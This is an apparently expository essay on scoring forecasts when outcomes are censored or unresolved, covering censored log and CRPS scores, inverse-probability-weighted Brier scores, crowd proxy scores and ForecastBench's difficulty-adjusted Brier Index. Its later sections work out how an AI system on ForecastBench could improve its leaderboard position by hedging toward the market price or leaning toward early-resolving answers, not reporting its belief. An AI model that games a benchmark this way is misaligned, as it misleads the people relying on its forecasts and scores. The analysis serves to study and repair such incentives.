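Zobolas and colleagues show that the right-censored log score becomes improper if some events never happen and some cases are never censored, because a forecast that gives too little probability to "never" can then score better than the true probabilities. This happens because their formula for the expected score leaves out cases in which neither the event nor censoring ever occurs. Many forecasting questions are about events that may never happen, but a real grader has a last day of observation and can score those cases as open on that day. In the example, they correspond to the 60 old questions that resolved "no". Leaving them out would make 100% by year ten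 the best forecast, while scoring them with −ln(1 − F(10)) makes the best forecast 40%.

### A similar score that goes wrong

The log score punishes a forecaster severely for giving a low density to the time when the event happens. A gentler alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. At every time s, it takes the Brier score for the question "Has the event happened by now?", and it adds up these scores over time. For an event at time t, this gives

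∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds.

The first part of the CRPS formula penalizes probability placed too early, and the second penalizes probability placed too late. In 2020 Anand Avati and colleagues proposed the Survival-CRPS, a version for censored data. It uses the full formula for events the grader has seen. For a case still open at time c, it keeps only the first part, computed up to c.

That seems to be the same idea as in the right-censored log score, but it treats open questions differently from those that resolved "yes". An open question stops counting at its censoring time, while one that resolved "yes" counts forever, even at ages for which the grader would have had no information if the event had not happened.

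The example shows the effect. Just before year ten, the Survival-CRPS counts all 50 events, 40 from old questions and 10 from young ones. Against them it counts only the 60 old questions without an event, because the 90 open ones stopped counting at year two. The part of the total that depends on the forecast for that time is

50(1 − F)² + 60F²,

which is lowest at F = 50/110, or 45.5%. This is the same answer as when the grader simply dropped the open questions. The distortion begins as soon as the young questions stop counting. Up to year two the best report is honest, reaching 10%, and immediately afterwards it jumps to 20/110, or 18%. For a forecaster who can see the dates, the best report on a young question jumps to 100%.

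Rindt and colleagues found the flaw in Avati and colleagues' argument that the Survival-CRPS is proper. The argument was that the score resembles a weighted CRPS, which is proper. But if the weight is 1 up to the censoring time c and 0 afterwards, the second integral also has to stop at c, and in the Survival-CRPS it continues. Rindt and colleagues also tested the score on a million simulated cases in which events took far longer than the observation period. The true forecast got a Survival-CRPS of 3.9, while a forecast that put the events much too early got 1.6 (lower is better). The right-censored log score was better for the true forecast, at 0.51 against 0.63.

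If the grader knows every censoring time, the repair is to stop both integrals there. At year ten this leaves only the old questions, with 40 events against 60 non-events, and the best report is 40%. If the censoring times of resolved cases are unknown, the averaging method of Jonkers and colleagues replaces the second integral with

∫ₜ^∞ [G(s)/G(t)] (1 − F(s))² ds,

where G(s) is the chance that a case's censoring time is later than s. The weight G(s)/G(t) is the chance that a case observed until t would also have stayed under observation until s.

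In the example, every question has a censoring time of at least two years, and half have a censoring time of ten years. Just before year ten, each of the 20 events from the first two years gets a weight of 0.5, so they count as 10. The 30 later events get a weight of 1, because they could only come from old questions. The total is again 40 events against 60 non-events.

Jonkers and colleagues compared the repaired CRPS and the right-censored log score in simulations with four patterns of censoring. Both scores ranked the true forecast first every time. In the pattern where observation stopped on a fixed date, the true forecast had a log score of 0.381 and the closest competing forecast had 0.404. The two forecasts' repaired CRPS values were 0.1129 and 0.1133, a gap so small that a different sample of 1,000 cases might reverse it.

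### Training on cut-off samples

The same principle can train a model that doesn't output probabilities. Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen's engression method trains a neural network to turn a description of a case and random noise into a possible outcome. Running the network many times produces a sample of outcomes, which is the forecast. Training uses the energy score, which is related to the CRPS but also works for several event times at once. The score rewards samples for being close to what happened and for being spread out, and it is best on average when they follow the true distribution.

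In censored engression, the version by Jonkers and colleagues, the training program caps sampled event times at the censoring time before comparing them with the data. If a patient left after 50 hours, sampled times of 80 and 500 hours both become 50. The model therefore receives no penalty for predicting an event after the patient left.

The first test used simulated cases with two event times each, where observation ended at a random moment. Ordinary engression, which treated the end of observation as if it were the event, had an energy score of 0.552 on the observed period (lower is better). Censored engression scored 0.490, close to the true distribution's 0.484. With ten event times per case, ordinary engression scored 1.640, censored engression 1.338, and the true distribution 1.313.

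Because the cases were simulated, Jonkers and colleagues could also score the models on the complete event times. With ten event times, censored engression scored 14.3, much worse than the truth, which scored 9.5. A more rigid model, which assumed a standard shape for the distribution of event times, did worse than censored engression on the observed period but better on the complete times, scoring 12.4. Its assumed shape apparently gave it a better guess about the period that no training data covered. A grader with only the censored data would have preferred censored engression and could not have discovered that the rigid model did better on the complete times.

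They then used intensive care records to forecast when patients would develop two signs of acute kidney injury, one from blood tests and one from urine output. Observation ended when the patient left intensive care or died. On patients from later years, the energy score for the two signs together fell from 43.4 with ordinary engression to 30.9 with the censored version. Most of that gain seems to come from handling the censoring correctly, since a quite different model trained with a censored log score reached 31.7.

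Predictions of kidney injury within 24 hours also became more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.071 instead of 0.081 on the observed period. These results show that the model predicts well what hospitals record before patients leave. They extend to what would have happened to patients afterwards only if censoring is independent, which is doubtful here because doctors discharge patients who are getting better. Jonkers and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences in severity could break this assumption.

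### Events with uncertain dates

The right-censored log score needs an exact date for every event that has happened, but some events are discovered only later. If an inspector finds nothing in January and then finds a secret facility in June, the inspector knows only that someone built it between the two inspections. Statisticians call this interval censoring. By the same principle, the grader would merge all the dates between the inspections into one outcome and score the forecast by −ln(F(b) − F(a)), where a and b are the inspection times.

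Jonkers and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hiroki Yanagisawa and Shunta Akiyama that develops a strictly proper log score for such data under additional assumptions about the censoring. Some such assumption is hard to avoid. If inspectors visit because they heard that building had begun, the dates of their visits carry information about the event, and a score that treats those dates as arbitrary can reward the wrong forecast.

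## Brier scores weighted by the chance of being observed

The right-censored log score requires a whole curve from the forecaster, but most forecasting questions ask only for the probability that an event happens by a deadline. With only that probability, a grader can still correct for open questions by giving some resolved questions more weight than others. Erika Graf and colleagues proposed a Brier score of this kind in 1999 for comparing medical prognoses. According to Zobolas and colleagues, this score and its average over many deadlines are by far the most widely used weighted scores in survival analysis.

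### How the weights restore honesty

Let p be the forecast probability that the event happens within time τ, and let G(t) be the chance that a question stays under observation for at least time t. The weighted Brier score of a question is

(1 − p)² / G(t) if the grader saw the event happen at time t, before the deadline,

p² / G(τ) if the grader observed the question up to the deadline without an event,

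0 if observation stopped before the deadline and before any event.

The factors 1/G(t) and 1/G(τ) are the inverse probability of censoring weights (IPCW). If only half of all questions stay under observation for five years, an event seen in year five counts double, because it also represents a similar event that the grader could not see.

To see why this works, take a question whose event happens at time t, before the deadline. Under independent censoring, the grader sees the event with chance G(t). The question then contributes (1 − p)²/G(t) with chance G(t) and nothing otherwise, which averages out to (1 − p)². In the same way, a question whose event does not happen by the deadline contributes p² on average. For a forecaster with belief b, the expected score is therefore

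b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²,

the same as if the grader had waited for every outcome, and the best report is b. Nothing in this argument depends on the squares, so the weights also work with the log score for a yes/no question.

In the ten-year example, all 200 questions are observed for at least two years, and half of them for ten. The 20 events from the first two years therefore count once each. The 30 later events, which the grader could see only among the old questions, count double, as do the 60 old questions that resolved "no". The 90 open questions get zero weight. The weighted totals are 20 + 2 × 30 = 80 for "yes" and 2 × 60 = 120 for "no", so the honest forecast of 40% gets the best score.

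The grader can estimate the one-half chance of staying under observation from the data. The usual way is the Kaplan–Meier method, with the end of observation treated as the event. At the two-year mark, 180 questions had not had an event, and the grader lost track of 90 of them, so the estimated chance of staying under observation is 90/180.

The weights can make a score noisy. If only one question in a hundred had been open for ten years, each late event would count a hundred times, and a few lucky guesses could decide a ranking. Kvamme and Borgan reduce this noise by capping the weights, for instance at 100, which introduces some bias. If no question has been open for ten years, G(τ) is zero and the grader cannot compute a ten-year score.

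Jonkers and colleagues derive the same score by averaging over possible censoring times. The average is a Brier score in which an event at time t has the weight G(τ)/G(t) and a question without an event has the weight 1. Dividing it by G(τ) gives the score of Graf and colleagues. For a single deadline, the division does not change which forecast is best. But when a grader adds up scores for many deadlines, the division gives late deadlines, for which few cases are left, as much influence as early ones.

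### When the forecaster can see the dates

The proof requires G(t), the chance that a question stays under observation, to be correct for each question given everything the forecaster can see. If the forecaster can't tell old questions from new ones, any given question has a 50% chance of staying under observation for ten years, which is the figure the grader used. If the forecaster can see the opening date, the chance is 100% for an old question and zero for a new one.

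Suppose the grader uses the pooled weights anyway. Only the 10 early events among the young questions are scored, so the best report for young questions is 100%. Among the old questions, the 10 early events count once, while the 30 later events and the 60 questions without an event count twice. This gives the early events too little weight, so the best report for old questions is 70/190, or about 37%. A forecaster who gives these two answers gets a better weighted Brier score (0.221) than one who honestly reports 40% for every question (0.240).

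Rindt and colleagues had identified the general form of this weakness. They showed that the weighted score with pooled weights is proper only if the censoring time is unrelated to what the forecaster can see, and they gave a simulation in which a wrong forecast scored better than the true one.

Weights that depend on the visible information can solve the problem, as long as every kind of question has some chance of a long observation. For example, suppose half the questions in a set concern treaties and half concern software, with the same true chances as before, but 75% of the treaty questions and 25% of the software questions are old. With pooled weights, the best reports are 38% for treaties and 45% for software. If the grader instead estimates the chance of a long observation separately for each topic, late treaty questions get a weight of 4/3, late software questions get a weight of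 4, and the best report is 40% for both topics.

This remedy fails with opening dates because no recently opened question has been observed for ten years, so there are none to give extra weight. Kvamme and Borgan show that if a grader puts the exact, known censoring times into the formula, every weight becomes 1 or drops out. The score is then the ordinary Brier score with the open questions removed, which is the faulty shortcut the weights were supposed to replace.

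| What the grader does | Best report, dates hidden | Best report on old questions, dates visible | Best report on young questions, dates visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same weights for all questions | 40% | 37% | 100% |
| Uses exact weights for each opening date | 45.5% | 40% | 100% |
| Leaves out all young questions | 40% | 40% | No ten-year score |

In practice, graders estimate the weights with a statistical model, and the better the model can infer the opening date, the closer the result gets to the second row. Kvamme and Borgan ran into this when they trained two neural networks of the same structure to predict when subscribers to a music service would leave. One handled censoring correctly, while the other ignored customers once they were censored, which biased it towards predicting that people leave. With Kaplan–Meier weights, the biased network scored better at long horizons,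 where its bias should have been largest. When a neural network estimated the weights, the network that handled censoring correctly scored better at most horizons, but the biased one still scored better at the longest. Nobody knows the true probabilities for these customers, so the comparison cannot prove that the score favoured the wrong network, but it does show that the choice of weights can change which network scores better.

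The third row of the table is Kvamme and Borgan's repair from the first section, which they call the "administrative Brier score". Zobolas and colleagues remark that Kvamme and Borgan did not formally prove it proper, but the proof is short. The opening date alone determines whether a question is in the sample, and the grader knows the answer to every question in the sample, so the ordinary proof for the Brier score applies. The repair needs no estimated weights, but it needs the censoring time of every case, so it cannot be used in a study that people leave at unpredictable moments.

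A wrong model of the censoring can still rank forecasts correctly. In one simulation, Jonkers and colleagues let the censoring time depend on features of each case, then deliberately estimated it with pooled methods that ignored those features. With Kaplan–Meier estimates, their Brier score, their CRPS and a score for quantiles all ranked the true forecast first among five. With a more rigid model of the censoring times, the Brier score ranked a nearly correct forecast slightly ahead of the true one, 0.1273 to 0.1279. But none of the wrong forecasts in that test was designed to exploit the weights, as a forecaster trained on the score might learn to do.

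### When the forecast sets its own weights

Yanagisawa corrects for open questions differently. His scores leave the resolved questions at their normal weight and split each open question between "yes" and "no". For the Brier score at a deadline τ, an open question with censoring time c gets

w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p², where w = (F(τ) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)).

Here w is the chance that the event will happen by the deadline, given that it has not happened so far. In the example, w is one third, which makes 40% the best report, as the previous section showed. Yanagisawa proves that this score is proper if the weights are correct, and that the same holds for similar extensions of the log score and two other scores.

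The grader doesn't have the true curve F. If the grader uses the curve from the forecast being scored instead, the forecaster can change the weights by changing the forecast. Someone who can see the dates and reports 100% on the young questions gets a perfect score on them, while the honest forecaster scores 0.24. The score is perfect because the 10 early events were "yes" and the forecast implies w = 1, so the grader also counts the 90 open questions as "yes".

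Hiding the dates reduces the gain from the trick but doesn't eliminate it. A forecaster can report 25% and claim that all of this probability falls within the first two years. That makes w zero, so every open question counts as "no", and the score improves from 0.24 to 0.1875. If the grader also scores the two-year forecast, the false claim worsens that score, but the total for the two deadlines is still 0.300, which is better than the 0.330 for honest forecasts.

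Jonkers and colleagues tested such self-computed weights in simulations with 1,000 cases, five competing forecasts and four patterns of censoring. The table shows where the true forecast ranked, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The ranked probability score adds up Brier scores over many deadlines. The pinball score measures the accuracy of predicted quantiles, such as the time by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

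| Score with self-computed weights | Fixed cut-off | Random censoring | Censoring depends on the case | Built to be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brier score over all time periods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Brier score at single deadlines | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ranked probability score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pinball score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of the true forecast's losses are so narrow that they could easily be chance. In the third pattern, its Brier score at single deadlines was 0.1020, against 0.1019 for the best wrong forecast (lower is better). The gap was larger under the ranked probability score. With a fixed cut-off, the true forecast scored 1.68 and the best wrong one 1.47. When Jonkers and colleagues computed the weights from the true curve instead, each of these scores ranked the true forecast first in all four patterns.

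The last pattern was deliberately misleading. Half of all events happened shortly after time 10 and the other half shortly after time 20. In 60% of cases, observation stopped just before the first group of events. The other four forecasts gave the first group a probability between 0.1% and 5% and put nearly all the probability on the second.

At any deadline between the two groups, the true forecast is 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 on every case. The exploiting forecasts are close to 0%. Their penalty is almost a full point on each case in which the grader saw an early event, but those were under a fifth of the total. On the censored cases their penalty is almost zero, because their own weights imply that the event is still far off. Over the 25 deadlines between the groups, the total penalty was 6.25 for the true forecast and 4.60 for the best exploiting forecast. With correct weights,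 the lowest total an exploiting forecast could get was 10.55.

This is an argument against using Yanagisawa's weighted scores for evaluation, which he rejects too. He recommends only the simplified log score for that purpose, because all the others depend on weights that nobody knows. During training, he takes the weights from the model's own forecast, which is less risky than it sounds. The program computes the weights from the current forecast, holds them fixed while it improves the forecast, then computes new weights and repeats.

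In the example with hidden dates, this procedure converges on the right answer, 40%. Suppose the model already has the correct two-year probability, 10%, but starts with a ten-year forecast of 25%. Then w is one sixth, the 90 open questions add 15 to the 50 events already seen, and the best forecast for those weights is 65/200, or 32.5%. The next round gives 36.25%, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 40%. The old questions move the forecast towards the truth. When dates are visible, the old questions don't affect forecasts on young ones, so any ten-year forecast of 10% or more on a young question stays the same from round to round. The method therefore neither rewards nor corrects exaggeration on young questions.

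The weights must stay fixed within each round, because a training program that computed each answer's reward with that answer's own weights would favour the exploiting forecasts.

Yanagisawa's results on three medical datasets also suggest that errors in the weights matter. All four of his scores are proper when the weights are correct, but models trained with the log and Brier versions did better than those trained with the ranked probability and pinball versions. He points out that most weights in the log and Brier versions are close to 0 or 1 whatever the forecast, so a bad estimate can do less harm.

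Jonkers and colleagues instead estimate the chance of staying under observation from the censoring records. They either use a separate sample or split the data into parts and calculate the weights for each part from the others. A forecaster who cannot influence when observation stops cannot change these weights.

### Do cases that never resolve break the score?

Zobolas and colleagues raise the same objection to the weighted Brier score as to the right-censored log score. They argue that it is improper if some events never happen and some cases are never censored, even when censoring is independent and the grader knows the exact weights. Let ε be the chance that both are true of a case, so that neither an event nor the end of observation is ever recorded. If S is the true chance that the event has not happened by the deadline, they find that the best report for S is

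(S − ε/G(τ)) / (1 − ε/G(τ)),

which is lower than S. Suppose that 20% of events never happen and 20% of cases are never censored, which makes ε 0.04. With S at 60% and G(τ) at 50%, the best report is 56.5%. A forecaster would do best to overstate the chance of the event, at 43.5% instead of 40%. The formula implies that the bias grows as the deadline moves later, since more events have happened and fewer cases remain under observation.

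If this is right, it contradicts the proof at the start of this section, which made no exception for events that never happen. As with the log score, this is because their expected score leaves out cases where neither an event nor the end of observation ever occurs.

But the scoring formula does give such a case a score. The grader observed it up to the deadline and saw no event, so it contributes (1 − s)²/G(τ), where s is the reported chance of no event. These cases have probability ε, so they add

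ε(1 − s)² / G(τ)

to the expected score. The expected score that Zobolas and colleagues derive is

s²(1 − S) + (1 − s)²(S − ε/G(τ)).

The missing term cancels the −ε/G(τ), leaving s²(1 − S) + (1 − s)²S. This is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is minimized at s = S.

The bias therefore appears only if the grader discards the cases that never end. If the grader instead records them as still open on the last day of checking, every case has a censoring time and ε is zero. By Zobolas and colleagues' theorem, the score is then strictly proper at any deadline that some cases reach. Kvamme and Borgan's calculation of the expected score and the proof by Jonkers and colleagues both include the cases that are still open, so neither finds a bias. The mathematics in the three papers is compatible, and Zobolas and colleagues are mistaken only in calling the bias a property of the score itself.

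The omission can still happen by accident. The formula in their paper counts a case as event-free only if its recorded time is later than the deadline. In the ten-year example, the 60 old questions that resolved "no" have a recorded time of exactly ten years. A program that applied this condition literally would leave out all 60, and the best report would rise to 100%. The grader has to include questions observed up to and including the deadline, both in the score and in the weights.

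### What the simulations support

Zobolas and colleagues also looked for the bias in simulated data. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 1,000 combinations of a true distribution, a censoring pattern and a wrong forecast. They recorded a violation if the wrong forecasts had a significantly better average score than the true ones. The table shows how often violations occurred when the grader knew the true weights.

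| Test cases per combination | Deadline at 10th percentile of observed times | At the median | At 90th percentile | Average over many deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6% | 7.4% | 12.1% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| 250 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The right-censored log score had no violations at any sample size. Zobolas and colleagues attribute the Brier score's failures to cases that last longer than the longest observation in a small sample. But their formula predicts almost no bias at early deadlines, where violations were most common. A likelier cause is that they chose the deadlines from the same few cases they then scored. If the deadline is the 10th percentile of ten observed times, one case in ten has ended by then, whatever the true probability was. A grader can avoid this by fixing the deadline before looking at the data.

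Their best evidence for a lasting bias comes from a further simulation with a fixed cut-off date, when 20% of events had yet to happen. Even with 10,000 cases, 6.35% of runs had violations at the late deadline. But if the late deadline was again the 90th percentile of the observed times, it would have fallen exactly on the cut-off whenever more than a tenth of the cases reached the cut-off without an event. The "later than" rule would then have removed every case without an event, which alone would have made the score wrong.

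The Brier score at a single late deadline is a poor basis for comparing forecasters. In another test, Zobolas and colleagues fitted nine models to simulated patients and compared each model's scores with its distance from the truth. On 1,000 test cases, the Brier score at a single deadline barely separated good models from bad ones, especially under heavy censoring. The average over many deadlines ranked the models roughly in the right order, though models close to the truth sometimes scored better than the truth itself. The right-censored log score separated good models from bad ones most clearly.

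They advise against using the weighted Brier score at a single deadline and recommend averaging it over deadlines up to about the 80th percentile of the observed times, with at least 50 to 100 test cases. Under those conditions, they consider earlier studies that used the averaged score largely trustworthy. The advice is sound even without the theory of residual cases, because scores at late deadlines rely on a few heavily weighted observations. However, stopping at the 80th percentile leaves forecasts for the latest period ungraded, which is a drawback for anyone who cares about the long run.

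### When something else ends the question

A grader who uses censoring weights assumes that an unseen event could still happen, but sometimes another event has made it impossible. Suppose 100 questions ask whether a minister will resign within ten years. In the first year 20 of the ministers die, 40 resign later, and 40 are still in office at the end. The right forecast is 40%. A grader who treats the deaths as censoring gives each of the other 80 questions a weight of 1.25. The weighted counts are then 50 for "yes" and 50 for "no", so a forecaster gets the best weighted score by reporting 50%, as if half of the dead ministers would have resigned.

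A minister's death can rule out the event being forecast, such as a resignation. Statisticians call these competing risks. A single yes/no question can simply resolve as "no" when the minister dies, but a forecaster who predicts both how and when a minister will leave office needs a score that covers all the possible endings together. In 2025 Julie Alberge and colleagues proposed one that adjusts for censoring and is strictly proper. According to Jonkers and colleagues, it applies to endings that exclude one another and is mainly meant to make training efficient.

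## Scoring against the crowd: proxy scores and ForecastBench

Censoring weights can't help with a set of ten-year questions that all opened last month. To score forecasts on these questions, the grader has to compare them with something other than the outcomes.

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) suggested scoring forecasts against a proxy for the outcome that is available as soon as the forecasts are made, such as a combination of many people's forecasts on the same question. In one of their examples, forecasters predict the winner of each of the 50 states in a US presidential election, and all the results arrive on one night, too late to give the better forecasters more weight. In another, an intelligence agency has to hire analysts before their forecasts resolve. The proxy version of the Brier score is (p − z)², where p is the report and z is the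 proxy, and lower is again better.

### When a proxy makes honesty pay

The forecaster usually doesn't know what the proxy will be. If it expects an average of m, its expected score is

(p − m)² + Var(z),

where Var(z) is the variance of the proxy, a measure of how far it tends to stray from m. The report affects only the first term, so the best report is m. This is the honest report only if the forecaster expects the proxy to equal its own belief b on average. Witkowski and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased, and they prove that the score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased.

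The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 with probability b and 0 otherwise. A proxy can be far from the true probability on every question and still be unbiased. Its errors then make the score noisier without changing the best report.

Real crowds have a fairly good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched the observed event rates, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Among questions that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 20%, about 20% turn out "yes". Such a crowd's forecast is an unbiased proxy for a forecaster whose knowledge the crowd already shares, because that forecaster has no reason to expect the crowd to be too high or too low. But a forecaster who knows more may believe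 30% and expect the crowd to say 20%. The proxy is biased for that forecaster, even if the crowd is perfectly calibrated overall.

Combining forecasts well can remove some of this bias, as a coin example from Witkowski and colleagues illustrates. A coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. Two forecasters each toss it once in private and then predict a public toss. One who saw heads should say 68%, and also thinks there is a 68% chance that the other saw heads. If the other did, both say 68%. If not, the other says 32% and the average is 50%. The expected average is therefore

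0.68 × 68% + 0.32 × 50% = 62%,

so a forecaster scored against the plain average does best to report 62% (leaving aside that its own report is half of that average). But two heads together are stronger evidence than one, and the right combined forecast after two heads is 76.5%. Putting that in place of the first 68% raises the expected proxy to 68%, and honesty is best again. In this example, pushing the average away from 50%, or extremizing it, gives exactly the right combination.

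The delay before grading matters too, because the crowd may learn what the forecaster knows. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives two examples. On the day before the election, the company's forecasters gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance, while the price on Polymarket, a prediction market, implied 43%. The Democrat won, so 52% was the better forecast. But scored against that day's price, it would have had a penalty of 0.0081, and a copy of the price would have had none. In Kansas, the forecasters' estimate on 26 October was 52%, when the price implied 38%. Scored against the price a week later, which was 53%, their estimate would have had a penalty of 0.0001, and a copy of the 26 October price would have had 0.0225.

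Good Judgment sells forecasts, and it picked these races from a set of 16. Across the full set, its forecasters had a somewhat better average Brier score than Polymarket, regardless of who won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. Still, the cases show how a forecaster who is ahead of the market can get a bad proxy score one day and a good one a week later. Such a score gives forecasters a reason to report honestly only if they expect the market to catch up before grading.

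### A test on tournament forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested how well their score identifies the better of two forecasters. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's 2013–14 season, after reducing the data to 426 people and 98 questions. The proxy for each question was the extremized average of everyone's forecasts from the first week.

They took the 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they repeatedly drew 30 of these questions and used the outcomes to decide which forecaster had done better. They then drew up to 30 other questions, scored the pair on them with the proxy, and checked whether the same forecaster came out ahead. With 30 questions in the second set, the same forecaster came out ahead 65% of the time, compared with 71% when they scored that set with outcomes instead of the proxy.

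Neither figure directly measures how often a score identifies the better forecaster, because luck also affects the first set. After correcting for this, Witkowski and colleagues estimated that scores from 30 outcomes identify the better forecaster 82% of the time, and 30 proxy scores do so 73% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so proxy scores provide roughly 70% of the improvement that outcome scores do, and they are available months earlier.

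With four questions or fewer, scoring against the proxy identified the better forecaster slightly more often than scoring against outcomes. Scoring against a single outcome favors whichever forecaster gave the actual result a higher probability, which is mostly luck, while scoring against a crowd forecast of 60% or 70% favors the more reasonable forecaster. With more questions, the luck averages out but the proxy's bias remains, and its success rate seemed to level off below that of outcomes.

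This test covered evaluation but not incentives, because the forecasters expected to be scored on outcomes and had no reason to guess the crowd's average. If they had known that the average would determine their scores, they might have reported different forecasts. They could also have shifted the average together, since it consisted of their own forecasts. Research on scoring forecasters against each other addresses this problem.

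### ForecastBench and the 24% answer

The best-known use of a crowd proxy to score AI systems is in ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, AI systems receive a new set of questions, currently 500. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as stock prices or counts of riots. Each of these resolves on a fixed date regardless of the answer, so leaving out the ones not yet due favors neither "yes" nor "no". The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of these can resolve early.

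In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts on resolved market questions against the outcome. Until a question resolved, they scored the forecast every night by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd price, reasoning that crowd prices move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. Conference slides from ForecastBench (2025) repeat the rule.

Suppose an AI system believes that an event has a 30% chance, and expects the crowd price on grading day to be 20%. There is a 40% chance that the question will have resolved by then, and this chance is the same whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The part of the expected score that depends on the report is

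0.4(p − 0.3)² + 0.6(p − 0.2)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24%. In general, if r is the chance that the question has resolved, the best report is rb + (1 − r)m, a blend of the belief and the expected price.

| Report | Penalty if scored on the outcome | Penalty if scored on the price | Expected penalty under the mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 |
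| 24% | 0.0036 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 20% (expected price) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0040 |

The penalties in the table leave out the part of each score that is the same whatever the system reports. A system that reports 24% is hedging against being graded before the question resolves. That number is neither the probability it believes nor the price it expects. Submitting the expected price also scores better here than reporting the system's true belief, as it does whenever the question is more likely to be open than resolved on grading day.

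If every question eventually resolves and only the final score matters, r is 1 and the honest report is best. But ForecastBench publishes its ranking every night, and new systems join it after 50 days. A developer who wants to announce a good position on joining cares about the score that day, when many questions are still open.

### What a good price can repair

With a good price, the same rule can reward honest forecasts on young questions even when the forecaster can see the dates, which the methods in earlier sections could not do. In the ten-year example, 10 of the 100 young questions had resolved "yes" by grading day, and each of the other 90 still had a one-third chance of doing so.

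A correct crowd price on the open questions would be one third. The best report on young questions is then the average of ten 1s and ninety one-thirds, which is 40%, the honest forecast. Scoring an open question by the squared distance between the forecast and the price creates the same incentives as Yanagisawa's method of splitting the question between "yes" and "no", using the price to set the weights. The forecaster can't change those weights by reporting a different number, unless it also trades.

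The result depends on how accurate the crowd's price is. If the crowd put the open questions at 20%, the best report on young questions would fall to 28%. The proxy is hardest to verify on long-running questions, where it is most useful, because the grader can't check a price for a ten-year question against the outcome until much later.

### Subtracting the difficulty

ForecastBench has changed its scoring since 2024. Different systems answer different questions, and a plain average would favor those that happened to get easy ones. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a "difficulty-adjusted" Brier score. For a resolved market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price itself. If q is that price and y the outcome, the adjusted score is

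(p − y)² − (q − y)².

A negative number means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from how all the systems did on it and how well each system did on other questions.

Subtracting the same amount from every possible report on a question can't change which report is best. The amount here does depend on the outcome, but it doesn't depend on p. For a forecaster with belief b, the expected adjusted score is

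(p − b)² − (q − b)²,

which is lowest at p = b. With a belief of 30% and a price of 20%, the honest forecaster expects −0.01, and one who copies the price gets exactly zero. On dataset questions, a system's own forecasts have a slight influence on the estimated difficulty, but with hundreds of systems this can hardly matter.

The adjustment makes comparisons fairer, but not perfectly fair. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis by a forum author outside the institute, Dominus (2026) reports that the average system trails the market by less on questions where the price is near 50%. A system that received many such questions would therefore look better than it is. For the human forecasters on ForecastBench, Dominus found that correcting for their mix of questions changed the adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

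### The Brier Index

The numbers on the public leaderboard have gone through one more step. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has shown a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it rises whenever the Brier score falls. Two readers objected, and an addendum of 5 March 2026 withdrew the claim. With a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 100%.

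The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance of "yes", the best forecast to report is about 72%, and with 250 it is within a tenth of a percentage point of 70%. The square root doesn't change the ranking, because ForecastBench takes it after averaging the Brier scores, so the system with the better average also has the better index. If it took the square root of each question's score before averaging, the ranking would reward forecasts of 0% and 100%.

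The index also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Before taking the square root, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each adjusted score. Dominus calculated that this average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. The human forecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same period, although their forecasts dated from July 2024 and their adjusted score barely changed.

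### Do open questions still count?

ForecastBench seems to have stopped scoring open market questions against the market price. The human forecasters answered 90 market questions, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. Dominus used only those 57, added back the average difficulty, and got an index of 75.58, which matches the 75.6 shown on the leaderboard. If the other 33 questions still counted, this match would be a coincidence. The inference is fairly strong, though it rests on one number.

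If the inference is right, systems no longer have a reason to hedge toward the market price, but the problem with dropping open questions returns. One of the market questions is "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" Until 2030 it can resolve only as "yes", so a system that answers 100% isn't penalized on the leaderboard before then. Subtracting the market's score doesn't help, because the same amount is subtracted whatever the system answers.

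Suppose that in the ten-year example the market correctly prices all 200 questions at 40%, and a system with no knowledge of its own adds five points to every price. Of the 110 resolved questions, 50 are "yes", and the system's average adjusted score is −0.003. It appears to beat the market, but only because it leans toward the answer that can come early. Most ForecastBench questions run for less than ten years, but a new system joins the leaderboard after 50 days, when the surplus of early answers is largest.

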